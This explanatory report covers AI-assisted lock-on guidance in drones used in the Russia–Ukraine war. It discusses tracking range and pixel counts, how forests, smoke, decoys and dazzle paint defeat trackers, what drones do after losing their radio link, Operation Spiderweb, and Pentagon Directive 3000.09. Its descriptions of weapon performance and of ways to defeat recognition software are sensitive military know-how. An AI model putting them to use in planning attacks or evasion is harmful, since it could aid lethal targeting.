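| 300 m | 600 m | 15 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 100 m | 200 m | 45 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 20 m | 40 m | 224 pixels | 16 pixels |

Nine pixels may be enough for a tracker to follow a dark spot across a pale field, but they are too few to tell an army truck from a bus. From the front, a truck is only about 2.5 metres wide and spans three pixels.

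CSIS reports that recognition and lock-on once worked from about 300 metres, but now work from an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. At those distances, this camera would show the truck as only two to five pixels, too few for any recogniser, so these results must come from better optics or larger targets. A lens with a 23-degree view, for example, would spread the same 1,280 pixels over a fifth of the width, and the truck at 500 metres would again be 45 pixels long. However, a narrow view makes it harder to find the target, and a vehicle that swerves leaves the picture sooner.

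UAS Vision gives a shorter distance, saying that TFL-1 takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. The two figures are compatible, because CSIS gives the distance at which software can pick out a target, while UAS Vision gives the distance over which one cheap module guides the drone. But other evidence suggests that CSIS's average describes good equipment rather than typical equipment. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In September 2026 the defence ministry's test required drones to acquire an armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, a threshold that would be odd if a kilometre had been normal for a year and a half.

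The lock-on distance matters because jammers can cut off the pilot's video as the drone nears its target. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who locks on at 500 metres does so before the drone enters that zone, but one who can recognise the target only at 200 metres may already have lost the video. Against the stronger jammers described earlier, the pilot would need to lock on from further away.

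Locking on early also gives the lock more time to fail. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 30 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and its tracker has to find the target in about 900 consecutive frames. From a kilometre away, it has to do so in about 1,800.

### How the lock breaks

Heorhii Volkov, who commands the drone unit Yasni Ochi in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted targeting often fails in forests because the trees confuse it. Branches cover part of the vehicle, the tracker's patch fills with leaves, and one clump of leaves looks much like the next. Hills can also hide a moving vehicle. Other soldiers said guidance works best on flat, open ground.

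Smoke and dust blur the edges that the tracker uses to hold its box in place, and the box can drift with the smoke or dust. Fire can make a target easier to track. In the Kharkiv region, Volkov's team sent long-range drones with AI targeting against a hidden vehicle, and the AI came on only after the first hit. Volkov finds such systems most useful when the target is already burning and easy to see. They can help with later strikes, since a vehicle may need several hits, but someone has to make the first hit without the AI's help.

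When a vehicle turns, its image changes, and the stored patch may stop matching it. At 100 metres, a truck that turns from side-on to head-on shrinks from 45 pixels wide to 16 in a second or two. The drone must also change course while this happens. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said his drones had trouble homing in on moving targets, and the pilot from the 110th Brigade found the same.

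An object that resembles the target can draw the box away, or a recogniser can mistake it for the target from the start. Volkov says the software sometimes mistakes puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. This looks like drift, though the footage can't prove it. The last seconds are a likely time for drift because the picture changes fastest then. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone closes from 100 to 20 metres in less than five seconds, and the vehicle becomes five times as long in the picture.

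In poor light the picture has less contrast and more noise. CSIS lists night, fog, rain and snow among the conditions that weaken both ordinary and infrared cameras. A thermal camera can find a warm engine in the dark, but thermal pictures usually have fewer pixels. At 640 pixels across, with the same 90-degree view, the truck at 500 metres would be four or five pixels long. Cheap cameras cause similar problems in daylight, and Euromaidan Press names poor camera quality among the main reasons for mixed results.

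Guidance has worked better against fixed targets well behind the front. Lyuba Shipovich, head of the Ukrainian technology organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting is most effective at 40 to 120 kilometres, against jamming stations, radars and air defences. These targets stand still, and strikes on them are less likely to hit friendly troops. She said units generally avoided AI targeting at the front line. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War found that guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones, but that quadcopters had difficulty getting close enough to a target to use it.

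Some front-line pilots are more positive. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, quoted in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, says his crew could not have hit a particular tank without the extra guidance. A tank is large and distinctively shaped, so his account does not contradict Volkov's complaints about vehicles among trees.

Most of the complaints date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Axe describes wide adoption since then. Developers have had time to retrain their software and fit better cameras. Retraining can stop the software from mistaking puddles for trucks, but it can't make a truck hidden behind a hedge visible to the drone.

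### Decoys and camouflage

Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions as decoys. CSIS is inconsistent about how well guidance copes with them. It says AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main problems for recognition because they confuse both algorithms and operators. The Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers team, which builds recognition software, tests its models on pictures kept out of the training set, including tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. CSIS doesn't give the scores.

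The effect of a decoy depends on whether a person or software chooses the target. If an operator marks an inflatable tank, the tracker will follow it, so the decoy only has to fool the operator. If recognition software searches for targets by itself, the decoy has to look enough like the pictures the software was trained on. A disguise has to make a real vehicle look unlike those pictures.

In 2026, when Ukrainian drones were hunting trucks on the supply roads, Russian crews painted their trucks in black and white zebra stripes, and later in swirls. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks unlike anything the software has learned. De Cubber agrees that unfamiliar patterns would affect a recogniser. Developers have to keep the software narrow, which makes the problem worse. As De Cubber points out, nobody wants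 software trained on military buses to include school buses.

TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* argues that the stripes are probably meant to keep a truck below the recogniser's threshold while the drone is searching, and that they matter less during the final approach. Once an operator has marked a striped truck, the paint may help the drone, because a tracker holds strong contrasts more easily than plain green. TWZ adds that the paint may not affect infrared cameras, that the trucks stand out to human eyes, and that developers could train drones to look for the stripes.

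Russia began using a similar trick in 2023, laying tyres on the wings of its bombers. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to identify an aircraft. She was speaking about models in general, so her remark doesn't show that tyres caused any Ukrainian weapon to miss a bomber.

How long a disguise lasts depends on how quickly developers can retrain the recognition software. Humphreys expects them to need thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, after which the Russians can change the pattern and start again. Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, sounds more confident in an interview with LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). He says that developers can retrain a model fairly quickly, that reconnaissance studies a target area beforehand, and that good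 recognition software does much better than a person. Humphreys says a person would easily see through the paint. Both could be right if the software does better than a person on vehicles it has learned and worse on new disguises, but Savanevskyi's company sells the software and he gives no test results.

Savanevskyi also says that decoys affect autonomous and piloted drones the same way. He argues that if one vehicle in ten is real, the attacker faces the same problem with either kind of drone. This is true if the decoys are perfect copies, but a crude dummy may fool only software, and a good copy under a net may fool only a tired pilot.

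By November 2026 Russian troops had set up false firing positions along roads in occupied territory, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, which cites The Moscow Times. Pickup trucks carried uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN thinks the decoys are probably meant for drones with machine vision, such as the American Hornet-2, but says there is no reliable data on whether they work. Their purpose is also uncertain, since Russian units were already placing mannequins at the front in 2024, according to a Telegraph report relayed by the Ukrainian agency UNIAN, when the aim was most likely to make human FPV pilots waste their drones.

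## What a drone does when contact is lost

When the radio link fails, the flight software steers the drone according to its lost-link default, which the maker or the crew sets before take-off. Very short dropouts usually don't trigger this default. In the recorded attack that Euromaidan Press described, the pilot confirmed a target despite several early dropouts.

### Five possible defaults

| Default | What the drone does | Main risks |
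|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to the launch point | It may lead the enemy to its crew, or bring a live warhead back to them |
| Land | Comes down where it is | The enemy may recover it intact, or its charge may lie there unexploded |
| Circle and wait | Stays in the area until contact resumes | It may never regain contact, and it is easy to shoot down |
| Disarm or self-destruct | Makes the warhead safe, or blows up in flight | Any jammer that breaks the link ends the attack |
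| Continue | Carries on with its route or its attack | Nobody can stop it if the target is wrong or the situation changes |

A drone can return home after losing contact only if it can determine its position. The FPV drones that Jajcay flew had no satellite receiver or compass, so they could not have found their way back. Returning also reduces range, because a drone that keeps half its battery for the trip home can attack only half as far away.

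A drone that lands after losing contact gives the enemy something to study. CSIS found that an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, and that encrypting its software slows the copying considerably.

Circling makes sense if a hill blocked the signal, since the drone can climb and regain it. If a jammer caused the loss, the drone circles within the jamming until its battery runs out or someone shoots it down.

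Blaze, an interceptor drone from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, which supplies Ukraine, blows itself up if its link breaks. According to UNIAN, relaying an August 2026 report by Business Insider, it uses radar and computer vision to lock on to an enemy drone, and a person confirms the attack. Interceptors usually fly over the country they defend, so an armed one that nobody controls endangers the people it is meant to protect. Over the front line, the same default would let a Russian jammer destroy every drone that came within its range.

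### Why a one-way drone carries on

An FPV drone that loses its link 300 metres from a truck and ten kilometres from its pilot probably doesn't have enough battery left to fly back. The crew loses the $500 drone whether it lands, circles, blows itself up or continues the attack, but only continuing might destroy the truck, so any chance of a hit is a gain for them. This reasoning leaves out the harm a mistake could do to people near the truck.

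A drone that is meant to fly again usually returns when it loses contact. A reconnaissance quadcopter, or a bomber that drops its munitions and flies home, is worth more to its unit than another minute over the target.

Some strike drones lose contact even when nobody jams them. The Hornet, a mid-range strike drone, communicates through a Starlink terminal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break its connection to the satellite. Continuing without contact can therefore be part of an ordinary Hornet attack.

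The drone can finish an attack by itself only if the operator has already marked a target. Euromaidan Press notes that a person still has to fly the drone to a point where the guidance can take over, and that the mission may fail if contact breaks before then.

### What the operator has authorised

Under the continue default, a lock-on drone keeps attacking the object its operator marked, without further permission, until it hits something or can no longer fly. The operator has authorised an attack only on that object, not on the next truck in the column, even if the software later confuses the two.

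The operator chooses the target at lock-on, but he can change his mind until the link fails. Until then, the software steers and he supervises. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions, and a pilot using VGI-9 can still nudge the drone during its descent. Other systems give the operator less control. Ukraine's defence ministry, quoted by UNIAN, says the operator of a drone called LITAVR controls only its speed in the terminal phase, and everything else is automatic. It is unclear from this description whether he can break off the attack.

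Breaking off an attack late in the dive is technically possible. In a field test outside Kyiv, The Fourth Law's drone stopped its dive two metres short of a parked Lada.

A pilot needs both radio links to call off an attack in response to new information, the video link to see that something has changed and the control link to act on it. If the video fails first, he can still send a command, but he has to rely on his last picture or on a reconnaissance drone watching the target. If the control link fails first, he may see a civilian car stop beside the target and be unable to stop the attack. A jammer beside the target usually cuts the control link first.

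Once the control link fails, nobody can carry out the legal duty to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

### How many seconds pass without a person

The time from lock-on to impact is the distance to the target divided by the drone's speed. The table assumes a drone flying at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) towards a parked target, and shows how far people and cars nearby can move in that time.

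| Lock-on distance | Time to impact | Person walking at 5 km/h | Car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 20 seconds | 28 m | 280 m |
| 1 km | 40 seconds | 56 m | 560 m |
| 2 km | 80 seconds | 110 m | 1,100 m |

The speed is only illustrative. At the 60 km/h used in earlier examples, the same distances take 30, 60 and 120 seconds.

These times are the longest a drone could fly towards a parked target without human control, because they apply when the link fails immediately after lock-on. If the link fails only when the drone comes within 200 to 300 metres of a portable jammer, nobody controls it for the last 8 to 12 seconds.

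The time from lock-on to impact depends on how the target is moving. If a truck is driving towards the drone at 60 km/h, the drone reaches it 12 seconds after locking on from 500 metres. If the truck is driving away at that speed, the drone needs a minute. If the drone locks on from two kilometres behind, it needs four minutes, and the truck travels four kilometres in that time, which could take it from an open road into a village.

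Better cameras and software lengthen the time between lock-on and impact by letting drones lock on from farther away. CSIS reports that lock-on range has grown from 300 metres to one kilometre, which at 25 metres a second raises the maximum time from 12 seconds to 40. At longer range, the operator also has to decide earlier and from a smaller image of the target.

Soldiers already use weapons they can't recall, such as artillery shells, which take about 40 seconds to land when fired from 15 kilometres away. But a shell lands near the point where the crew aimed it, whereas a drone follows a moving vehicle and may switch to another object if its tracker drifts. The drone can therefore do harm over a much larger area in the same time.

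### What could end the attack after the link fails

The simplest way for a designer to limit a drone that has lost contact is a time limit, because it needs only a clock. If the drone ended its attack after a little more than the expected flight time, it could still hit a parked truck but would not chase a moving one for four minutes.

An area limit is harder, because the drone has to know its position when satellite navigation may be jammed. It could compare the ground with stored maps, as some longer-range drones do, but this adds cost and complexity to a cheap quadcopter.

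The drone could also disarm itself when it loses the target, but a simple tracker can't detect that it has drifted, so the drone would probably need a recogniser as well.

UNIAN's descriptions of the Hornet, LITAVR and The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module mention no time limit, area limit or automatic disarming after contact is lost. Such limits may exist, and makers have a good reason to keep them secret, because a Russian driver who knew that a drone stopped its pursuit after 30 seconds could try to hide for that long. But without published limits, outsiders cannot check how long or how far a drone that has lost contact will pursue its target.

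It is also unclear what these drones do if the lock breaks after the link is lost. They might fly straight on, search for the target again or fall to the ground with the charge still live.

### Operation Spiderweb

The best-known attack by drones that kept going after losing contact took place on 1 June 2025, when the SBU, Ukraine's security service, struck four air bases deep inside Russia. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, agents smuggled the drones into Russia and launched them from hidden compartments in cargo trucks.

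SBU head Vasyl Maliuk said the operation used 117 drones and took one year, six months and nine days to carry out (Vialko, *Operation Spiderweb*). Ukrinform's *SBU used custom-designed drones for Operation Spiderweb* names the bases as Olenya, Ivanovo, Dyagilevo and Belaya and gives the Ukrainian damage estimate of more than $7 billion. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including Tu-95, Tu-160 and Tu-22 bombers, A-50 radar planes, transport aircraft and tankers. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* adds that the SBU described many of the aircraft as beyond repair. These figures come from the SBU, which carried out the attack.

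Maliuk told Interfax-Ukraine that he had gathered the best drone operators from the SBU's Alpha unit. They arrived at the control point at five in the morning and gave up their phones. Each received a specific aircraft as a target, a planned route, and a model of the terrain with its buildings. The launch containers had solar panels and batteries to keep the drones charged, in case the operation had to take place in winter.

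SBU sources told UNN, in *Special operation "Spiderweb"*, that the service's own engineers had designed and built the drones used in the operation, and that operators could fly them in real time from thousands of kilometres away. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes them as probably adapted from commercially available FPV drones. Both accounts may be partly right, since the SBU could have built its drones around off-the-shelf parts.

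Chatham House reports that the drones used ArduPilot, free autopilot software that let them stay on course when a pilot temporarily lost the signal. The autopilot also keeps a drone steady, which presumably made these drones easier to fly over a long and possibly delayed connection than the unstable FPV drones used at the front.

According to an SBU statement quoted by the defence publisher Janes, some drones that lost their signal "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". The drones then detonated their warheads automatically after "approaching and contacting a specifically designated target".

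This statement doesn't establish that the drones found and attacked aircraft by themselves, though it is often taken as evidence that they did. A drone can follow a planned route without recognising anything. Janes points out that the software can fly a drone to set waypoints without a pilot, and that a screenshot from the operation shows this function. Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the targets. A Tu-95 is more than 45 metres long, so a drone that flew to a parked bomber's known position could hit it without detecting it, if its navigation worked and the bomber had not moved.

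The accounts also differ on what triggered the warheads. In UNIAN's version, which came through Business Insider 14 months after the operation, they activated when the drones detected targets, which would mean software had identified something. The wording quoted by Janes refers to contact with a target, which an ordinary impact fuse would explain. The Janes wording is better evidence because it comes from the SBU's own statement.

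Chatham House also cites reports that the planners used old Russian aircraft in museums as training data so that the drones would hit weak spots. If so, the drones may have carried recognition software. But the reports don't establish whether that software could choose an aircraft or only find a weak spot on one an operator had already chosen.

The SBU did not say how many drones lost contact or whether any of those hit an aircraft. This is hard to tell from video, because a drone that has lost its video link sends back no pictures of its last seconds. Maliuk's account and the operators' real-time control suggest that people chose the aircraft and that the autopilot kept some drones flying during gaps in the signal.

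### The Pentagon's rule on lost communications

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets rules for designing, testing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including drones that lose contact. It does not bind Ukraine or Russia, but it is a written standard that can be used to compare their drones.

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense directive included a lost-communications rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Designers must ensure that a weapon with poor or no communications doesn't select and attack targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". A selected target could be an individual object or a specific group. A drone that loses contact may therefore finish an attack, but it may not choose a new target.

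That sentence was in the policy section of the 2012 edition but is not in the policy section of the 2023 edition. The newer edition still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Examples include some missiles that lock on after launch, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A weapon with any mode in which it is meant to choose targets itself generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and approval at the same level before it enters service. The exceptions are mainly for defending bases and vehicles. According to Lawfare, the directive does not ban any type of weapon and only determines which ones need the extra review.

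The 2023 policy section also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its link can't get that input, so it has to be able to end the attack by itself.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered another update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The memorandum is meant to speed up military use of AI and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). On 13 August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still listed the January 2023 edition unchanged.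 The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new edition.

### Testing the drones against the rule

A lock-on drone whose operator marked a truck before the link failed complies with the 2012 rule because the target was already selected and the drone only completes the approach. It should also count as semi-autonomous under the 2023 definition, much like a missile that locks on after launch.

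If a drone's tracker drifts on to another vehicle, the drone attacks a target nobody selected. But the rule governs how designers build a weapon, so an accidental drift is a malfunction rather than a forbidden design. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the 2023 edition lists degraded communications among the causes of such failures.

A drone with a recogniser is harder to judge. Suppose it loses sight of the marked truck behind some trees, and its software then picks the most likely truck on the far side. The drone is still trying to finish the authorised attack if the software is searching for the marked truck. But if the software will accept any truck, the drone is choosing a target after losing contact, which the 2012 rule forbids. An operator might avoid this problem by selecting the whole column beforehand, because the rule allows specific groups of targets, but a lock-on drone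 normally receives only one target.

The time and area requirement is harder for these drones to meet. A reviewer might accept an attack on a parked truck without any special limit, because it ends within seconds and close to where the operator expected. To meet the requirement during a four-minute chase into a village, the drone would need some way to detect that it had gone too far and stop. No such limit is public for the Ukrainian lock-on systems described above.

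A fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies by hand until impact probably falls outside the directive, which excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, including by wire.

Whether the Spiderweb drones would pass the 2012 rule depends on which account of the operation is correct. They would pass if each operator had a specific aircraft and the drone followed its planned route to it, because the target had been selected beforehand. If another aircraft was on the same stand when the drone arrived, the drone would hit the wrong one, but it would not have selected that target itself.

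If the drones instead looked for any aircraft resembling those in the museums, they might still pass the 2012 rule, provided that an operator had selected the bombers on that airfield as a specific group. Without that selection, a drone that lost contact would be choosing its own target. It would fail the rule, and an American version designed to work this way would need senior review under the 2023 edition.

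## Drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen

Most lock-on systems at the front are add-ons. A guidance company supplies a small computer with its software, a drone maker installs it in a drone it already builds, and units order the result as one product. Competing drone makers may therefore sell different drones with the same guidance, and a count of "AI systems" can refer to modules, drones or companies. By November 2025, Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some in thousands of drones, according to the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*.

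### The Fourth Law's TFL-1

The best-documented module comes from The Fourth Law, the company that tested its guidance on a parked Lada. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, made home pet cameras before moving into military technology in 2023, according to a profile by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry. He also founded Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras for FPV drones.

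TFL-1 fits only quadcopters. The Fourth Law started with them because front-line units use FPV drones more than any other kind, and it plans a version for fixed-wing aircraft. The operator flies towards the target and marks it, and the module steers for the last 500 metres. In July 2026 the company released a joint drone, the Kolibri 10 Advance, with TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's largest FPV makers. The two companies claim that it can lock on from up to 1,000 metres, even to a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour, according to DroneXL (2026). *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Channel 24, reports that the operator can move the aim point or correct the attack until the link fails.

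The only distance reported by a user is shorter, at 400 metres. A soldier whose unit tried the module in 2025 said it followed a moving target from that far away, according to Inshe TV's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), a Ukrainian summary of a report in Le Monde. Channel 24 adds that the module recognises objects as small as one square metre. That can hardly apply at 1,000 metres, because an object one metre across would fill less than one pixel through the wide lens in the earlier example. At 100 metres it would fill about six.

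TFL-1 also has a cruise mode, which keeps the drone's course, height and speed steady when jamming cuts the control link before lock-on. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone maker complained in summer 2024 that Russian forces were jamming along the front line rather than beside the drones' targets, so pilots struggled to keep contact after launch. In cruise mode at 80 kilometres an hour, a drone would cross a jammed belt one kilometre deep in 45 seconds, and the pilot could then look for a target as usual. Neither Channel 24 nor Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports how the flight ends if contact never returns.

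The module costs $50 to $100, according to RBC-Ukraine, and DroneXL found it selling for around $70 in October 2025. The drone maker Vyriy announced mass production of a guided version of its ten-inch FPV drone in September 2025, according to Hubina's (2025) *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, which is based on a Fourth Law press release. Vyriy's head, Oleksii Babenko, said that a key aim had been to limit how much the module added to the drone's price, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. The guided drone cost 18,500 hryvnias, then about $448. The Fourth Law's own daytime model, the Lupynis-10, costs 20,500 hryvnias.

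Night vision adds much more to a drone's price than terminal guidance does. The night version of the Lupynis-10 sells for 48,000 hryvnias, according to Channel 24's *Працює вночі та під РЕБ*. It has a thermal camera from Odd Systems and locks on at 50 to 800 metres, but it carries only one kilogram, compared with up to four for the daytime model. The camera probably accounts for most of the price difference. The company also sells a kit that spots Shahed drones, for about $800 with a thermal camera of the same family and $300 without, so the camera costs roughly $500. Russian troops move more of their supplies and vehicles at night, so a unit that buys only the cheaper daytime model misses many of the targets it most wants to hit.

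The makers describe these drones as "codified", which means that the armed forces may use them and the state may pay for them. Units can then order them, including with the points they earn for strikes. Codification doesn't show how often a drone hits. When Vyriy adopted the module, Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data.

RBC-Ukraine reported that about 20 brigades were using TFL-1 in November 2025, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor later reported that more than 30 military formations were using it. In July 2026 DroneXL, citing the trade publication The Defender, wrote that Ukrainian assembly lines were producing tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month. This is the largest production figure for any lock-on system, but it comes from trade reporting on a company that was promoting a new product at the time.

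Azhnyuk says the shortage of fibre-optic cable has helped sales. When Ukrainian Armor brought out an eight-inch FPV drone with TFL-1, he said that makers and units were switching to onboard guidance because it was cheaper, worked at longer range and needed fewer scarce parts, according to *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*. He has an interest in this explanation because he sells the alternative to fibre, but the rise in cable prices makes it believable.

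The Fourth Law has also adapted lock-on for bombers that return to their crews. With its TFL-2 module, the operator marks a target and starts the attack. The software tracks the target, allows for speed, wind and height, and releases the bomb at the calculated point. The drone then climbs away, and the operator takes back control to fly it home.

### NORDA Dynamics and other Ukrainian makers

NORDA Dynamics was selling its lock-on module, Underdog, in large numbers before TFL-1 reached the front. The company told Ukraine's Arms Monitor for *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy* that the module works on multicopters and fixed-wing aircraft and that dozens of Ukrainian drone makers have installed it. As with TFL-1, the pilot only has to mark the target.

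In autumn 2024, NORDA's chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, told Reuters that the company had sold more than 15,000 copies of its targeting software to drone makers and delivered more than 10,000 (*Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*). He was sure that drones using the software had destroyed three tanks and hit many supply vehicles, but said that jamming around valuable targets often made it impossible to confirm a strike on video.

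A year later, while announcing a new investment, the company's head, Nazar Bigun, spoke of "tens of thousands of combat applications" and called Underdog the most widespread terminal guidance in the combat zone, according to TechUkraine's *Ukraine's NORDA Dynamics Lands $1M to Scale War-Tested AI Drone Technology* (2025). His figure covers "autonomy modules" in general, and NORDA also sells StableLink, a module that holds a drone steady in the air without satellite navigation and works best on relay drones. The total may therefore include flights that were not attacks.

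Bigun prefers to call his products autonomous control systems rather than artificial intelligence. Another maker could use the same software and count its drones as AI drones, so national totals of "AI-enhanced" drones depend partly on marketing.

Two other Ukrainian firms supply drones or guidance of the same general kind:

- DoD Solution, a company in Lviv, makes lock-on software for medium-range attack drones. In December 2025 Ukrainian forces were using it against moving targets, according to Kohanets, in *New AI-Guided Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming*. The company's own material claims that its software can also identify targets, which leaves open how much of the choice remains with the operator.
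- F-Drones makes LITAVR, the drone that leaves its operator in charge of nothing but the speed during the terminal phase, by the defence ministry's description.

### The Hornet

The Hornet does the same job much farther from the front. It is a fixed-wing attack drone with a 2.2-metre wingspan, made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company owned by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian units have flown it since spring 2025. The maker publishes no specifications, and Shumlianskyi did not want to tell the Russians anything new, so he relied on open sources and Russian examinations of wreckage. He quotes an estimate by Julian Röpke, an analyst at the German newspaper Bild, that one Hornet costs less than €5,000.

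The Hornet usually flies along a road at a height of up to 200 metres. When its software detects objects, it shows the operator the type of each one, and he decides which to attack. The drone locks on at an average distance of 300 to 500 metres. It cruises at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour and can reach 200 in a dive, so it hits the target between five and 18 seconds after lock-on. During that time a jammer on the target truck has little effect, and the drone no longer needs its Starlink connection, which Zhluktenko said steep dives can break.

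Shumlianskyi reports that the Hornet has missed when its automatic lock-on failed to allow for small obstacles, or when it couldn't turn sharply enough in an automatic dive. In some cases, a Hornet changed target and attacked infantry. He infers from this that air-defence teams on the ground may be on its list of targets, but an operator could also have spotted the soldiers and decided to attack them instead. He says the Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode but doesn't say what triggers it, so it's unclear whether the mode limits an attack after contact is lost.

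The Hornets that reach roads far behind the front are modified. An officer of the First Corps Azov, a Ukrainian National Guard formation, told Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that the basic model flies about 50 kilometres. Units changed its propulsion and added Starlink and other communication systems that he wouldn't name. They began testing early in the winter, flew the first combat missions in January or February 2026, and were reaching up to 250 kilometres by June. Azov has made similar changes to the Darts, a Ukrainian-made fixed-wing drone.

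The officer described the attacks as daily work. Each unit has its own section of road, and intelligence officers tell the crews which vehicles and cargoes matter most. The crews then send drones to hunt along the road, sometimes several at once. In one video, one drone watches while another hits the target. Software helps find and recognise vehicles, then takes over in the terminal phase.

He insisted that the operator decides whether to strike, but called this a policy. The system can recognise and attack a target on its own. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War agrees that a Hornet can pick out a Russian truck with no connection to its pilot, but says the precise role of AI in the drone remains unclear, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. The operator has therefore chosen the target of a Hornet attack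 only if the crew used the drone that way, and viewers can't tell from a video of the impact whether they did.

The Azov officer attributes only about ten per cent of the Russian effort against drones to electronic warfare. The rest consists of interceptor drones, nets, observers and men with shotguns, whom the Russians have posted every 50 metres along their most important roads. Lock-on does not protect a drone from shotgun fire. The officer's estimate applies to roads well behind the front, where jammers are presumably scarcer than in the trenches.

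### Guidance kits from abroad

The largest single order with a published number is for 50,000 Ukrainian Shrike FPV drones. The drone maker SkyFall and the Swiss-American software company Auterion began delivering them to Ukraine in July 2026, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*. Workers in Germany install Auterion's guidance computer, Skynode S, in each drone, and a defence source told Rozouvan that the German government is paying. With this drone too, the operator's job ends once he has marked the target.

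Auterion says Skynode S works against moving targets when satellite navigation and radio links are both down. Everything in the report except the funding details comes from an Auterion representative. He said the kit turns a hand-flown drone into a precision weapon, but gave no price or hit rate.

Auterion has also set up a joint venture with the Ukrainian company Airlogix to build medium-range attack drones in Germany. An Auterion representative told Janes in February 2026 that the venture planned to make more than 5,000 a year and that the Ukrainian government had already asked for thousands. First deliveries were due that year.

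### Lock-on in Russian drones

Russia had lock-on first, in the Lancet-3 from mid to late 2023. The evidence is mostly combat footage. The Institute for the Study of War reviewed that footage and found successful strikes on artillery and rocket launchers, but none on camouflaged targets. The lock-on mode reportedly had glitches that winter, when one Lancet swerved into a pile of debris. In February 2024 Western experts questioned how automated the drone really was and whether it could recognise objects reliably. A video of a Lancet hitting a howitzer doesn't answer these questions, because the operator could have steered it all the way.

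There is some physical evidence of lock-on in Russian FPV drones. On 6 January 2024 the Ukrainian military analyst Serhii Flesh reported that he had intercepted video from a Russian FPV drone with machine vision and automatic target acquisition. Euromaidan Press' *They evolve* (2024) reports that in April the commander of the Ukrainian drone unit Magyar's Birds published an analysis of a captured drone of this kind, which had belonged to a Russian unit called Doomsday. So some Russian crews had lock-on at the front by early 2024, but we can't tell how many from two drones.

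Ukrainian jamming brought down the captured drone in Kherson region. The jamming may have reached the drone before its operator had marked a target, which would explain why the jamming worked.

Russian developers next showed the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, in June 2024, and say they put it into serial production in May 2025. They say that the operator chooses the target and the drone then strikes it by itself, without needing satellite navigation or contact with the pilot. Russian drone experts claimed that its autopilot uses stored maps and image recognition. The Institute for the Study of War gives no price or production figure for it. Reuters confirmed in November 2025 that Russia was using lock-on, but named no models.

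There is less evidence about Russia's drones than Ukraine's, partly because Ukrainian companies have good reasons to publicize their work. They list their drones with prices on a state marketplace, announce each approval, and seek investors in the European Union, Sweden and the United States. Russian developers depend more on their own government. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the Kremlin has been bringing the volunteer-led firms behind much of Russia's drone development under central control and has kept volunteer groups away from the front. This leaves fewer independent people to describe the drones.

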